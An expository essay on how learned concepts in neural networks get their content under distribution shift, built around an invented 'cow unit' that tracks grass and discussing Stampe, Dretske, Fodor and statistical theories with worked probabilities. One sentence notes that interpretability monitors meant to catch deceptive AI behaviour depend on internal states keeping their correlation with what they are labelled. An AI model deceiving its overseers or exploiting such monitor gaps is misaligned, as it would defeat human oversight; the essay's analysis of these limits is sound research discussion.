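# Reference and Content of Learned Concepts in AI Systems Under Distribution Shift

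## What does it mean to say that a learned concept has come to stand for something else?

Content and reference are philosophers' terms for what a thought, a word or an internal state is about. People who study trained AI systems now use much the same vocabulary. When they find a component of an image classifier that becomes active for photographs of cows, they call it a cow detector, or say that the network has learned the concept of a cow. Informational theories in the philosophy of mind support this usage, because they hold that a state is about whatever it reliably correlates with, or whatever reliably causes it, in normal conditions. But a component that correlated with cows in training may correlate with grass instead once cows and grass appear separately. This raises the question of whether the component is a cow detector that makes mistakes or a detector of something else, and if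 it is something else, how long that has been so.

### Units, activations and directions

An artificial neural network consists of units, also called neurons, stacked in layers. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes each unit as a weighted sum of its inputs and a function that turns the sum into an output. That output is the unit's activation. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last layer produces a score for each label, such as "cow" or "camel".

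Engineers train a network by giving it labelled examples, measuring the error in its predictions, and using gradient descent to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. Nobody specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to. Its pattern of response is a by-product of many small corrections aimed at predicting the final label. The result can still look orderly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the standard picture for images, in which early layers may come to work as edge detectors and later layers become sensitive to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

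Formally, a unit is a function f that takes an input x and returns a number, its activation. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses this definition and extends it to linear combinations of units, which are directions in activation space. If a layer has a thousand units, its activations for one photograph are the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each activation, and the weighted sum measures how far the photograph's point lies along that direction.

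Directions matter because single units are often poor candidates for concepts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recount that early work on image classifiers matched individual units with attributes such as red or vertical edge. Many researchers now suspect that networks represent attributes as nearly perpendicular directions, each spread over many units. Freiesleben reviews the evidence and finds that units thought to represent a concept often respond to it only weakly. The example below uses a single "cow unit" for simplicity, but the argument would be the same with a direction.

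### Representation, content and misrepresentation

A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something. Its content is what it is about, and this determines when the representation is correct or mistaken. Its reference is the thing, kind or property in the world that it picks out. If the content of a state is that a cow is present, its reference is cows as a kind.

Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a unit or a direction. The distinction helps avoid confusion because machine-learning researchers often use the word "feature" for both, so "the cow feature" may mean a unit in the network or a property of the photograph. Someone who knows everything about the vehicle, including every weight, can still disagree with someone else about the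 content.

Much of machine learning uses a looser notion, on which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes what this notion leaves out. Suppose a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup on her right. It is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet her internal states depend on the scene just as tightly as those of a person with ordinary sight, so a measure of information doesn't distinguish the two. Correlation also doesn't single out one content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary of an object, and with a small element of texture.

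A state misrepresents when it occurs in the absence of what it is about. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that a state can represent only if it can also misrepresent. This condition is reasonable, because a state that could not be wrong about cows would hardly be about cows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a fox seen in bad light triggers someone's "dog" state. We want to call this a mistaken report of "dog" rather than a correct report of "dog or fox", and the problem of justifying that choice is called the disjunction problem.

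The target of a representation is what the system's designers meant it to track, here cows. The proxy is a different feature that was correlated with the target in training, here grass. Designers rarely decide what an individual unit should track, so a unit usually gets its target from the label it helps to produce.

### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data a system meets later. With X for the input and Y for the correct label, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as a difference in joint distributions:

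P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y)

This covers changes of quite different sorts, and they bear differently on the question of content.

Base rates may change. Liu and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier that is trained while the disease is rare and deployed when it is common. P(Y) has changed, while P(X | Y), the way sick and healthy patients look, has stayed the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift. Suppose that cows become rarer among the photographs, but the cow photographs look the same as before and show pasture just as often. If some of the other photographs also show grass, a larger share of the grassy photographs now have no cow in them, so grass has become a worse sign of a cow.

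The correlation between target and proxy may also change. In a common test case, a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs have water behind them. It is later given photographs of waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues define this shift by distinguishing a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every environment (the bird) from one whose relation to the label varies (the background). *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) isolates this shift using artificial shapes. In training, all the squares are red, all the ellipses yellow and all the hearts blue, while in the test every shape occurs equally often in every colour. The correct label for a given picture stays the same, since a red heart is a heart in both settings, and only the label's relation to colour changes.

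Finally, the rule that links inputs to correct labels may change, so that P(Y | X) is different. Researchers call this concept shift or concept drift. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, it can arise where people define the classes relative to some frame of reference. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two distinct classes can merge into one. If the owners of a classifier decide to count bison as cows, for example, a photograph of a bison needs a new label even though the image is the same. This is a change in what the owners want from the system, which is different from a change in what the system's states are about.

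### The cow unit and four readings of its failure

An image classifier might learn from photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. One of its units, R, is highly active for these photographs, and the network relies on R when it outputs "cow". The classifier is then used on photographs taken on beaches, in barns and over empty fields. In this new setting, R is inactive for a cow on sand but active for a meadow with no animal in it. The correlation between the target (cows) and the proxy (grass) has changed, and R's activity follows the proxy.

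R is invented, but real classifiers show the same pattern. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) gives a version with cows on grass and camels on sand, taken from Beery and colleagues (2018). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that fail to recognize a cow at the beach, and report that a network may label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

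A small experiment of theirs shows how such a rule can go unnoticed. They trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters varied the location. It had learned to use location, and no test on images with the original arrangement could have revealed this.

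Some theory explains why training should favour the proxy. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose real task is "exclusive or", where the answer is yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. Neither condition is informative alone, but the training data also contain a simpler feature that happens to predict the answer. In this model, the simpler feature competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it. It is unclear how far the proof carries over to large image classifiers, but it makes a unit like R unsurprising.

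None of this yet says what R means. At least four accounts of its failure are available.

| Reading | R's content in training | R's content after the shift | R is active at an empty meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with content unchanged | cow | cow | R misrepresents |
| Proxy content all along | grass, or "cow or grass" | the same | R is correct, and the step from R to the label "cow" is at fault |
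| Changed content | cow | grass | R is correct, though it would have been mistaken in training |
| Content never settled | indeterminate between cow and grass | still indeterminate, unless later use settles it | R is neither definitely correct nor definitely mistaken |

The argument that R still represents cows, but now makes errors, is that R was learned because it helped to label cows, and that mistakes do not ordinarily destroy a concept. Someone who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk still has the concept of a dog. But if R is now wrong about cows most of the time, it becomes harder to say what makes it a bad cow detector rather than a good grass detector.

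The view that R represented the proxy, grass, all along fits the possibility that R is doing exactly what it always did. R would probably have responded to an empty meadow in the training set too. The content "cow or grass" suits a unit that also responds to cows on sand, which R does not. Both views face the worry that if we can always widen or replace the content until it covers whatever activates the state, the state is never wrong, and so it lacks the capacity to misrepresent that it needs to count as a representation.

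On the changed-content reading, or re-pointing, R once stood for cows and has literally come to stand for grass. Something must have changed to bring this about. If the engineers continue to train the network on the new photographs, the change in its weights is an obvious candidate. If they leave the weights alone, only R's relation to its surroundings is different, and the defender of re-pointing has to hold that this is enough. She must also allow for a transition. R's activation for the first empty meadow after the shift is presumably an error, but at some later point an identical activation for an identical photograph counts as correct.

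The last reading starts from the training history, in which cow and grass were present together almost every time R was active. Almost nothing in that history therefore favoured one over the other. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about rules in their star and moon case, where a network could not infer from the training data which solution its makers intended. Indeterminate content differs from the content "cow or grass". An empty meadow definitely satisfies "cow or grass", but on the last reading there is no fact about whether it satisfies R's content. A few exceptions in the training set, such as cows on bare earth, might be enough to settle R's content, but it is not obvious how many it would take.

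All four readings fit the same outputs. A complete record of the classifier's performance would list every photograph, R's activation for it and the resulting label. This record gives the function f, but identifying the cases in which R misrepresents also requires a correctness condition, which is the set of photographs in which the thing R is about is actually present. R's activation on an empty meadow is an error if R is about cows, but not if it is about grass. More photographs would only add values of f, which are the same on either reading. The fall in accuracy does not help to choose between the readings either, because the label "cow" on an empty meadow is wrong by the designers' standard on all of them.

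Intervening on a network provides more evidence about what it represents than observing its outputs, but does not settle the question by itself. On Freiesleben's definition, part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Suppose an experimenter deletes R and the network stops labelling pasture photographs "cow". She may have removed its cow detector, or the grass cue from which it inferred that a cow was likely. On the training photographs, R roughly meets the definition for both concepts. Other facts about the network's internals may favour one reading, but only given a theory of content that explains why those facts are relevant.

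### What R is about, and what the system will do

We can answer the practical question without answering the philosophical one. To predict what the classifier will do with beach photographs, we need to know how R responds to them and what the rest of the network does with that response, and experiments can show both. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a benchmark that places 33 classes of object against the same range of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest and desert, so that reliance on the object can be measured separately from reliance on the background. With similar results for cows, two people could agree on every prediction about the classifier and still disagree about whether R means cow.

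They could also agree that R means "cow" and still make different predictions, since R can have that content and make any number of mistakes. The label "cow detector" can therefore mislead. Williams and colleagues report that researchers hope to catch deceptive behaviour in AI systems by monitoring internal states, and such a monitor depends on the state continuing to correlate with what its label names. Likewise, a farmer who wired an alarm to R would need to know how R responds to cows on sand to predict whether the alarm will ring for a cow on the beach. Proof that R has meant "cow" all along would not give him that information.

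## How does triggering in normal conditions fix what a state is about?

We can't determine when the cow unit, R, is mistaken from a list of the photographs that activate it. Causal theories of content try to solve this problem by dividing a state's causes into those that count towards what it is about and those that trigger it in error. The difficulty is doing this without assuming in advance what the state means. Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske proposed early answers, and Jerry Fodor's criticism of them has shaped the debate since.

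### Fidelity conditions

Stampe's 1977 paper "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation" opposes the idea that a representation is about whatever it resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy, seemingly because she stood in front of the camera.

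Stampe proposes that a representation's content is whatever would produce it under a specified set of normal circumstances, which he calls fidelity conditions. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so a stump with twelve rings represents a tree that lived for twelve years. In a severe drought, the tree may fail to add a ring, and insects boring into the wood may leave marks that look like extra rings. The representation keeps its content when the fidelity conditions fail, so a twelve-year-old tree with eleven rings misrepresents its age.

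For a state in a visual system, normal conditions would presumably include good light, a moderate distance and an unobstructed view. A fox seen at dusk can therefore trigger a "dog" state without becoming part of its content. The Encyclopedia adds that, on this view, someone who takes foxes for dogs even in good light may have no representation of dogs, only one of the wider family that includes both.

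R is active for a sharp photograph of an empty meadow at noon, which offers a perfect view, so by the same reasoning R does not represent cows. Moving from pastures with cows to pastures without them does not change light, distance or obstruction, which affect how well a system can pick up what is in front of it. A defender of Stampe could still call the meadow abnormal because it lacks the cows that accompanied grass in training. But if "there is a cow wherever there is grass" can be a fidelity condition, so can almost any other regularity, and the theory needs a rule for choosing among them.

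### Information and certainty

Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information passes from a source to a receiver on average. Dretske wanted to say what a single signal conveys. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the book's central definition: a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

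P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the source. A chess player who learns that a knight is not on one square can work out that it is on another if she already knows that other pieces occupy the remaining squares it could have moved to. The second half of the definition excludes anything that was certain in advance. If every photograph in a collection had to show grass, R could not carry the information that grass was present.

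Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown (probability 0.91) and the information that it is horned (0.91) without carrying the information that it is both, since the probability of both may be below 0.9. Second, information could be lost in copying, even if every link in the chain met the threshold. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable. In a network, where each layer works on the output of the layer before, five such links could lower the probability to about 0.62. Third, a high probability is not enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

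Since almost nothing is certain in this sense, Dretske has to exclude some possibilities, such as a voltmeter's spring weakening or a prankster interfering with the meter. He uses the term "channel conditions" for the stable background against which we assess a signal, and he gives departures from them a probability of zero. Normal conditions enter his theory here, and he concedes that choosing what to treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

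The definition does not allow for misrepresentation. If R carries the information that a cow is present, the probability of a cow given R is 1, and R cannot be active without one. Dretske accepts this, saying that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks whether the states of language models can be about the world, argues that causal and informational relations cannot be all there is to content, because they do not allow for error.

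Suppose that R was active for 1,000 training photographs, of which 980 showed a cow on grass and 20 showed grass alone. Then P(cow | R) is 0.98 and P(grass | R) is 1, so under the definition R carried the information that grass was present but never the information that a cow was. Later theories relax the requirement of certainty and can give different results.

If there had been no empty meadows among the 1,000, both probabilities would have been 1, but Dretske has another way to separate cows from grass. He requires the signal to depend lawfully on what it indicates. If all the spheres in a certain place happen to be plastic, a neural state may carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. Likewise, if grass accompanied the cows only because of where photographers like to stand, R depended on grass and carried no information about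 cows. But farmers keep cows on pasture to feed them, so the pairing is neither a law of nature nor a coincidence, and the definition does not clearly cover such cases. The lawfulness requirement also matters more as networks grow. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlations between activations and properties of interest, so some of the correlates a researcher finds for a unit will be accidents.

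### The disjunction problem

Dretske needs to explain how a state can have content and still be wrong. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, argues that it is not enough to say that a state means whatever usually triggers it and that unusual triggers produce errors.

In the example of the fox in bad light, suppose the "dog" state, D, occurs 1,000 times, 950 times because of a dog and 50 times because of a fox. Then P(dog | D) is 0.95, while P(dog or fox | D) is 1. If a state means whatever it correlates with best, D means "dog or fox" and was right every time. Any supposed error can be counted as correct in the same way, by adding its cause to what the state means.

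Fodor holds that Dretske must accept the inference from better correlation to disjunctive content, because Dretske makes the same inference in another case. In that case, someone lives on a planet that has both ordinary water and a different liquid, XYZ, but she learns her concept of water from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske concludes that her concept covers both liquids, because ordinary water would have triggered the same response if she had met it. By this reasoning, what would have triggered a state counts towards its content along with what did.

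### A period of learning

Dretske's repair is to let only the learning period fix a state's content. He starts from maps, where blue ink means water even if the mapmaker puts it in the wrong place, because mapmakers use blue to carry that information. Nobody assigns such a job to a brain state, but Dretske thinks teaching has a similar effect. A child learning what birds are sees birds and other animals and receives feedback until some structure in her head responds selectively to birds. During this period, the teacher takes care that the signals are good enough to convey whether an animal is a bird. Afterwards, the structure keeps its content whatever triggers it, so if the child sees an airplane and says "bird", she has a false belief.

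Fodor objects that no moment divides learning from use. A child uses a word while she is still learning it, and keeps adjusting it long after her lessons stop. He doubts that even an idealized boundary could be sharp enough to separate truth from falsehood. He adds that the repair works only for learned states, which would mean that an innate representation could never be false.

His main objection grants a clear boundary between training and what follows, and supposes that the learning went perfectly. During training, the trainee produces R whenever S is present and never otherwise. Some time after a whistle ends the training, a different situation, T, triggers R. Dretske counts this R as an error. But T would also have triggered R if it had occurred shortly before the whistle. Since what would have happened counts as well as what did, the training established a correlation between R and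 "S or T", so R is true when T triggers it.

Dretske might deny that T would have triggered R during training. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, follows Fodor's later statement of the argument and considers this reply, using the example of a cat that someone mistakes for a dog on a dark night. If the cat would have triggered the "dog" state during training, the state means "dog or cat on a dark night", so it is not false when the cat triggers it. If the cat would not have triggered the state during training, there is no reason to expect it to do so later, and the error that Dretske wanted to explain never occurs.

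A remark in Dretske's own summary makes it still harder to argue that R's content is "cow". He asks why a child who has learned about water has not instead learned about oxygen atoms, which all water contains. He answers that we can test her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she does not respond to them, she had not become sensitive to oxygen. The concept she has acquired depends on the properties that actually cause her response. The corresponding test for R uses an empty meadow and a cow on sand. R is active for the meadow and inactive for the cow, so in training it became sensitive to grass. Dretske's criterion therefore supports the reading on which R's content was the proxy all along, whatever the training was supposed to teach.

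### Why these conditions and not others?

Fodor next considers whether an appeal to normal conditions could succeed where the learning period fails. In his first example, a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero although a current is flowing. We call this a wrong reading, rather than taking zero to mean "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know that the device is for measuring voltage. He contrasts this with a coin in someone's pocket, whose diameter varies with the air temperature and the owner's body heat. If we hold either steady, the diameter varies with the other, and nothing makes one of them what the coin represents and the other a background condition. Fodor concludes that we can tell normal conditions from causes only where a thing has a purpose, and he thinks that tree rings have none unless someone uses them as a calendar.

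He also has an argument that applies even if everyone agrees on which conditions are normal. Suppose a state means "dog" in conditions C1, which include good light. Then the present occurrence of the state would have meant "dog" if the light had been good, but this doesn't settle what the state means in bad light. In bad light, C2, dogs and foxes both trigger the state, and we could just as well say that it means "dog or fox" in C2. The theory must include a reason why the content in C1 should carry over to C2, when each set of conditions could fix its own content.

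For the cow unit, this is the dispute over re-pointing. Let C1 be the pastures in the training photographs and C2 the pastures without cows, and suppose that R meant "cow" in C1. Those who say that R now makes errors assume that it keeps this meaning in C2, while those who say that R has come to mean "grass" assume that its meaning in C2 depends on what triggers it there. We cannot use the formula "R means whatever triggers it in normal conditions" to decide between them until we know whether C1 still sets the standard for normal conditions.

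In 1984, Fodor concluded that a naturally occurring kind of purpose might supply the missing reason. He later turned to a theory on which the laws linking a state to its wrong triggers depend on the law linking it to the right one, and Dretske came to rely more on function. Fodor also argued that on any causal theory that uses normal conditions, a state can never misrepresent while conditions are normal. He thought this was acceptable, but it is harder to accept for a network. If the training photographs define what is normal, R cannot have been wrong about any of them, even though classifiers often make mistakes on their training data.

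### Three candidates for "normal" in a trained network

According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), theories of content differ on which environment supplies the relevant correlations. Teleological theories use the environment in which a creature evolved or perhaps learned, while informational theories rely more on its current surroundings. A classifier did not evolve, so the remaining candidates are its training data, its deployment environment and the conditions its designers had in mind.

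The training data are the closest counterpart to Dretske's learning situation, but they do not favour the content "cow". Suppose every photograph that activated R showed a cow on grass. If only frequency matters, "cow", "grass" and "cow on grass" all have a probability of 1 given R. As Fodor explains the theory, the content of a state is the most specific information it carries, so R would mean "cow on grass". This is not among the four readings, and it oddly makes R's activation at an empty meadow an error, but not its failure to activate for a cow on the beach. The content is instead "grass" if some of the training photographs that activated R showed empty meadows, as in the calculation above, or if frequency has to reflect lawful dependence. Neither frequency nor dependence gives the theorist a reason to disregard the grass, so obtaining "cow" requires a further one.

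If the current surroundings count as normal instead, R's usual trigger after the shift is a meadow, often without a cow, and R means "grass". Anyone who also holds that R meant "cow" before the shift has to accept re-pointing, and with it that R's response to an empty meadow changes from an error to a correct response. Two copies of the same network could also differ in content if one monitored a dairy farm and the other a golf course. A theorist who accepts this would have to say how long a network must stay in a place before the conditions there become normal.

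The designers wanted a system that would recognize cows, so their intentions seem the most likely source of the content "cow". But "the conditions the designers intended" could mean either of two things. It could mean the places where they intended to use the classifier, such as beaches, barns and fields. In these places grass triggers R and cows on sand do not, so R means "grass". It could also mean the conditions in which the classifier works as they intended, with R active when and only when a cow is present. R does mean "cow" if we consider only these conditions, but only because we used that answer to select them. The same method would give R almost any content. For example, if we consider only photographs in which grass and fences always occur together, R means "fence".

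Rønning explains two senses of "normal". The statistical sense describes what usually happens. The other, which Fodor and his opponents write with a capital N, describes what is supposed to happen. Hearts, for example, are supposed to pump blood, even if only one heart in the world succeeds. The training data and the deployment environment, taken as collections of photographs, supply only statistical norms. The designers supply a standard of correctness, but they get it from their own concept of a cow.

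*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training itself provides a standard. It treats training as a form of artificial selection in which a configuration of weights has the function of reducing the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. It suggests that this gives a clear sense of normal and abnormal pursuit of a goal. Weights can fail to perform this function, but a low loss on photographs where cows and grass always occur together does not determine whether a state is about cows or grass.

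### Frozen weights and corrected labels

Fodor's complaint that learning has no principled end has less force against many networks than against a child. Engineers often stop training on a definite date and freeze the weights. Errors can change the network only before that date, so there is a physical difference between shaping a state and using it. The date may still be arbitrary. Engineers may stop because the error stops falling or the budget runs out, and they could have released a version saved a week earlier. If R responded to slightly different photographs in that version, the content of the released R would depend on a budget decision. Dretske could accept this awkward result, since a child's schooling also ends for reasons unrelated to her concepts.

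Many systems also keep learning after release, or receive further training on new data. Fodor's complaint applies fully to these systems. Suppose the engineers resume training on photographs from a new region, where the pastures are mostly empty, and R still responds to grass. Nothing in the weights determines whether the new round is part of the learning period, in which case it helps to fix R's content, or use followed by repair, in which case R was making errors until the engineers corrected it.

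Freezing the weights marks a clear end to training, but it also strengthens the objection about confusable items. Dretske could at least suggest that a human trainee had changed between the whistle and the mistake, through forgetting or fatigue. A frozen network doesn't change, so if its computation involves no randomness, the same photograph always produces the same activation in R. An empty meadow that activates R now would therefore also have activated it when training ended. By Fodor's argument, the correlation that training established already included the meadow.

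Fodor considers one more reply on Dretske's behalf. If T had occurred during training, the teacher would have corrected the response to it, but she would not have corrected a response to S. Supervised learning works in a very similar way. If an empty meadow had appeared in the training set, it would have been labeled "no cow", so the output "cow" would have counted as an error and gradient descent would have adjusted the network's weights. The same output for a cow on grass would not have been corrected.

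One remaining difficulty is that the label corrects the network's output but does not determine whether R should change. Gradient descent could alter the weights leading into R, so that R stopped responding to meadows. Or it could alter the weights leading out of R, so that the network still detected grass but no longer treated it as strong evidence of a cow. In the first case, we might say that training was correcting R's errors about cows. In the second, R looks like a grass detector whose output the network had weighted too heavily. The outcome depends on the architecture, the other units and the number of such photographs, so showing that a label would have corrected the output does not show that it would have corrected R.

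Fodor himself raises the other difficulty. If content depends on what the teacher would have corrected, it depends on her intentions, and the theory has explained the content of one state by relying on the content of another. A supporter of Dretske might answer that the labels in a training set are only numbers in a file, which affect the weights whether or not anyone understands them. This is true of the labels that exist, but the appeal to what she would have corrected depends on a label for a photograph that was never in the file, and to say what that label would have been, we have to consult the labeller. Her habits aren't enough, because she might also label distant bison as cows. Her dispositions would then fit "cow or distant bison", and we would have the disjunction problem again for her. To exclude the bison, we have to say that she would have been wrong about them by the standard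 of what she meant.

How serious this problem is depends on what the theory is for. Fodor wanted to explain how anything in a purely physical world comes to be about anything else, so he could not take the labeller's intentions for granted. Someone who only wants to interpret an image classifier may be willing to take them for granted. The percent sign means what it does because people use it that way, and the output "cow" may get its meaning the same way. This explanation does not extend to R, because nobody assigned R a meaning and the labeller probably does not know that it exists.

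### Training without labels

Much current training uses no labeller. Landau and Keren mention next-token prediction, in which a language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word, and masked-patch prediction, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. In both, the correction comes from the next token or the hidden pixels. They also mention contrastive alignment, which can use pairs of images and captions. Captions are human descriptions, so systems trained on them are close to the labelled case.

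This answers part of Fodor's objection. If an empty meadow had appeared in training with one patch hidden, the contents of the patch would have corrected a wrong guess without anyone needing to intend anything about cows. People still affect training through the photographs they take and the texts they write, but as part of the environment the network learns from.

The standard of correctness also changes. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published conversation about research on network internals, points out that a classifier mistakes a raccoon for a cat only relative to our view that it should pick out cats. A language model that produces the sentence "the earth is flat" may have predicted the next tokens perfectly well, and if prediction is the standard, it has made no mistake. Mallory similarly argues, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, that the lists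 of numbers some systems learn for words have descriptive contents that are facts about the contexts in which the words appear, so the list for "cow" describes how people use the word "cow".

A reader who replied to the conversation suggests that prediction can still provide a standard for the state itself. Suppose that a cow seen at night activates an observer's "horse" state. If she confidently expects to see a horse when she turns on a flashlight, but sees a cow, she was mistaken. If she expected either animal with equal probability, perhaps the state meant "horse or cow at night". This test doesn't require a teacher, and the expectations that the state produces give a reason to prefer one content to a disjunction.

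We could apply the test to a unit like R in a network that fills in hidden patches of images. If R is active for an empty meadow and causes the network to fill a patch with a cow's legs, the hidden pixels show that the prediction was wrong. As with the labelled classifier, the error may be in R or in the step from R to the legs. The prediction can also be correct when there is no cow in the field, for example if the hidden patch shows the legs of a plywood cow.

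## Do statistical theories say that content moves when the statistics move?

Dretske's definition left no room for error, because a signal could indicate something only by making it certain. Several later theories compare probabilities instead, so a state can be about cows even if it sometimes occurs when no cow is present, as long as its statistical connection with cows is stronger than with anything else. A distribution shift can change which connection is strongest, even if the network stays the same. Whether the content of the cow unit, R, then changes depends on which probabilities the theory compares and which photographs they are calculated from.

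### Probabilities in two directions

The forward probability P(R | S) is the share of encounters with S that trigger the state R. The backward probability P(S | R) is the share of R's occurrences in which S is present. The two can differ widely. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, supposes that horses cause only 5% of his thoughts of horses, since most come from other thoughts or from conversation. But when a horse makes him think of anything, he thinks "horse" perhaps 99% of the time.

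Rupert bases his theory on the forward direction. In his theory, a mental term refers to the natural kind with the highest success rate, which is the number of times the kind's members have caused that term divided by the number of times they have caused any term. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind triggers a term in four of six encounters, and another in three of three. The term refers to the second kind, although the first has triggered it more often. Rupert limits this principle to basic terms whose reference does not depend on the thinker's intentions, such as an infant's term for objects. He designed it for human psychology, so applying it to R extends it.

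Marius Usher uses both directions. According to *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out the two conditions that R must meet to represent S:

- Object test: P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other object S′
- State test: P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other state R′

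The object test compares possible triggers of one state. Wolves and fat cats sometimes trigger a "dog" state, but dogs do so more reliably. The state test compares that state with others in the same system. An animal might also have a "mammal" state that dogs trigger more reliably than any other mammal it meets. That state still does not represent dogs, because a dog is more likely to be present when the "dog" state occurs than when the "mammal" state does.

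Both tests derive from mutual information, a measure of how much we can learn about one thing from another. For a single pair of events, it is the logarithm of P(R | S) / P(R), which compares how often R occurs when S is present with how often it occurs overall. When we compare objects S for one state R, P(R) is the same for all of them, so the object with the highest forward probability, P(R | S), also has the highest mutual information.

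Average mutual information takes account of R's silences as well as its occurrences, and of S's absences as well as its presences:

I(R; S) = Σ P(r, s) log₂ [P(r, s) / (P(r) P(s))]

Here r ranges over "R active" and "R inactive", and s over "S present" and "S absent". The result is in bits, where one bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac 2017) points out that mutual information is symmetrical, although representation is not. For example, the word "dog" refers to dogs, but dogs do not refer to the word.

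In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) proposes that the content of a neuron's responses depends on the set of causes with which they have the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". A particular response refers to whatever it depends on most in the conditions of that moment. In his example, a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion responds the same way when an experimenter flashes several lights in quick succession. The response refers to the flashes, but its content is still motion, so it misrepresents them.

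These theories can also accommodate frequent false alarms. Suppose a bird's "cat" state occurs for 90% of the cats it meets and 30% of everything else, and cats make up 1% of what it meets. Cats then cause only about 3% of the state's occurrences. Eliasmith proves that the state still has more mutual information with cats than with non-cats whenever a cat is more likely than a non-cat to trigger it. However, the proof treats all non-cats as a single category. If foxes trigger the state 95% of the time, they score higher than cats on the object test.

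### The cow unit with frozen weights

The measures can diverge for a less extreme version of R than the one that ignored cows on sand. In this invented example, R is active for 98% of photographs of a cow on grass, 60% of a cow without grass, 50% of grass without a cow, and 2% of photographs with neither. The weights are frozen, so these four rates stay the same throughout.

Half the photographs show cows, both in training and after the shift. In training, grass appears with 90% of the cows and in 10% of the other photographs, so:

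P(R | cow) = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.942

P(R | grass) = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.932

In deployment, grass appears in 20% of the photographs, whether or not they show a cow:

P(R | cow) = 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.676

P(R | grass) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.740

| Measure | Cow, training | Grass, training | Cow, deployment | Grass, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward probability | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.676 | 0.740 |
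| Backward probability | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.854 | 0.374 |
| Mutual information of the two events (bits) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Average mutual information (bits) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Cow scores higher than grass on the object test in training, but grass scores higher in deployment. If this test alone fixes content, R's content has changed from the target to the proxy without any change in the network. Yet a cow without grass activates R more often than grass without a cow does, so R is not especially sensitive to grass. Grass scores higher in deployment because photographs showing both raise its score more than they raise cow's. Half the photographs of grass also show a cow, whereas only a fifth of the photographs of cows also show grass.

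Average mutual information with R is higher for cow than for grass in both settings, and by a wide margin after the shift. The average also reflects how often R is active when grass or a cow is absent. In deployment, R is active for 31% of the photographs without grass but only 12% of those without a cow, so it is a much better guide to whether a cow is present than to whether grass is. On this measure, the content stays the same and R's activation for an empty meadow is an error. Eliasmith gives formulas for both kinds of mutual information and uses the one for single events in his proof about false alarms. The two measures give different contents for R after the shift, so we have to choose between them before we can use "highest statistical dependence" to determine what R is about.

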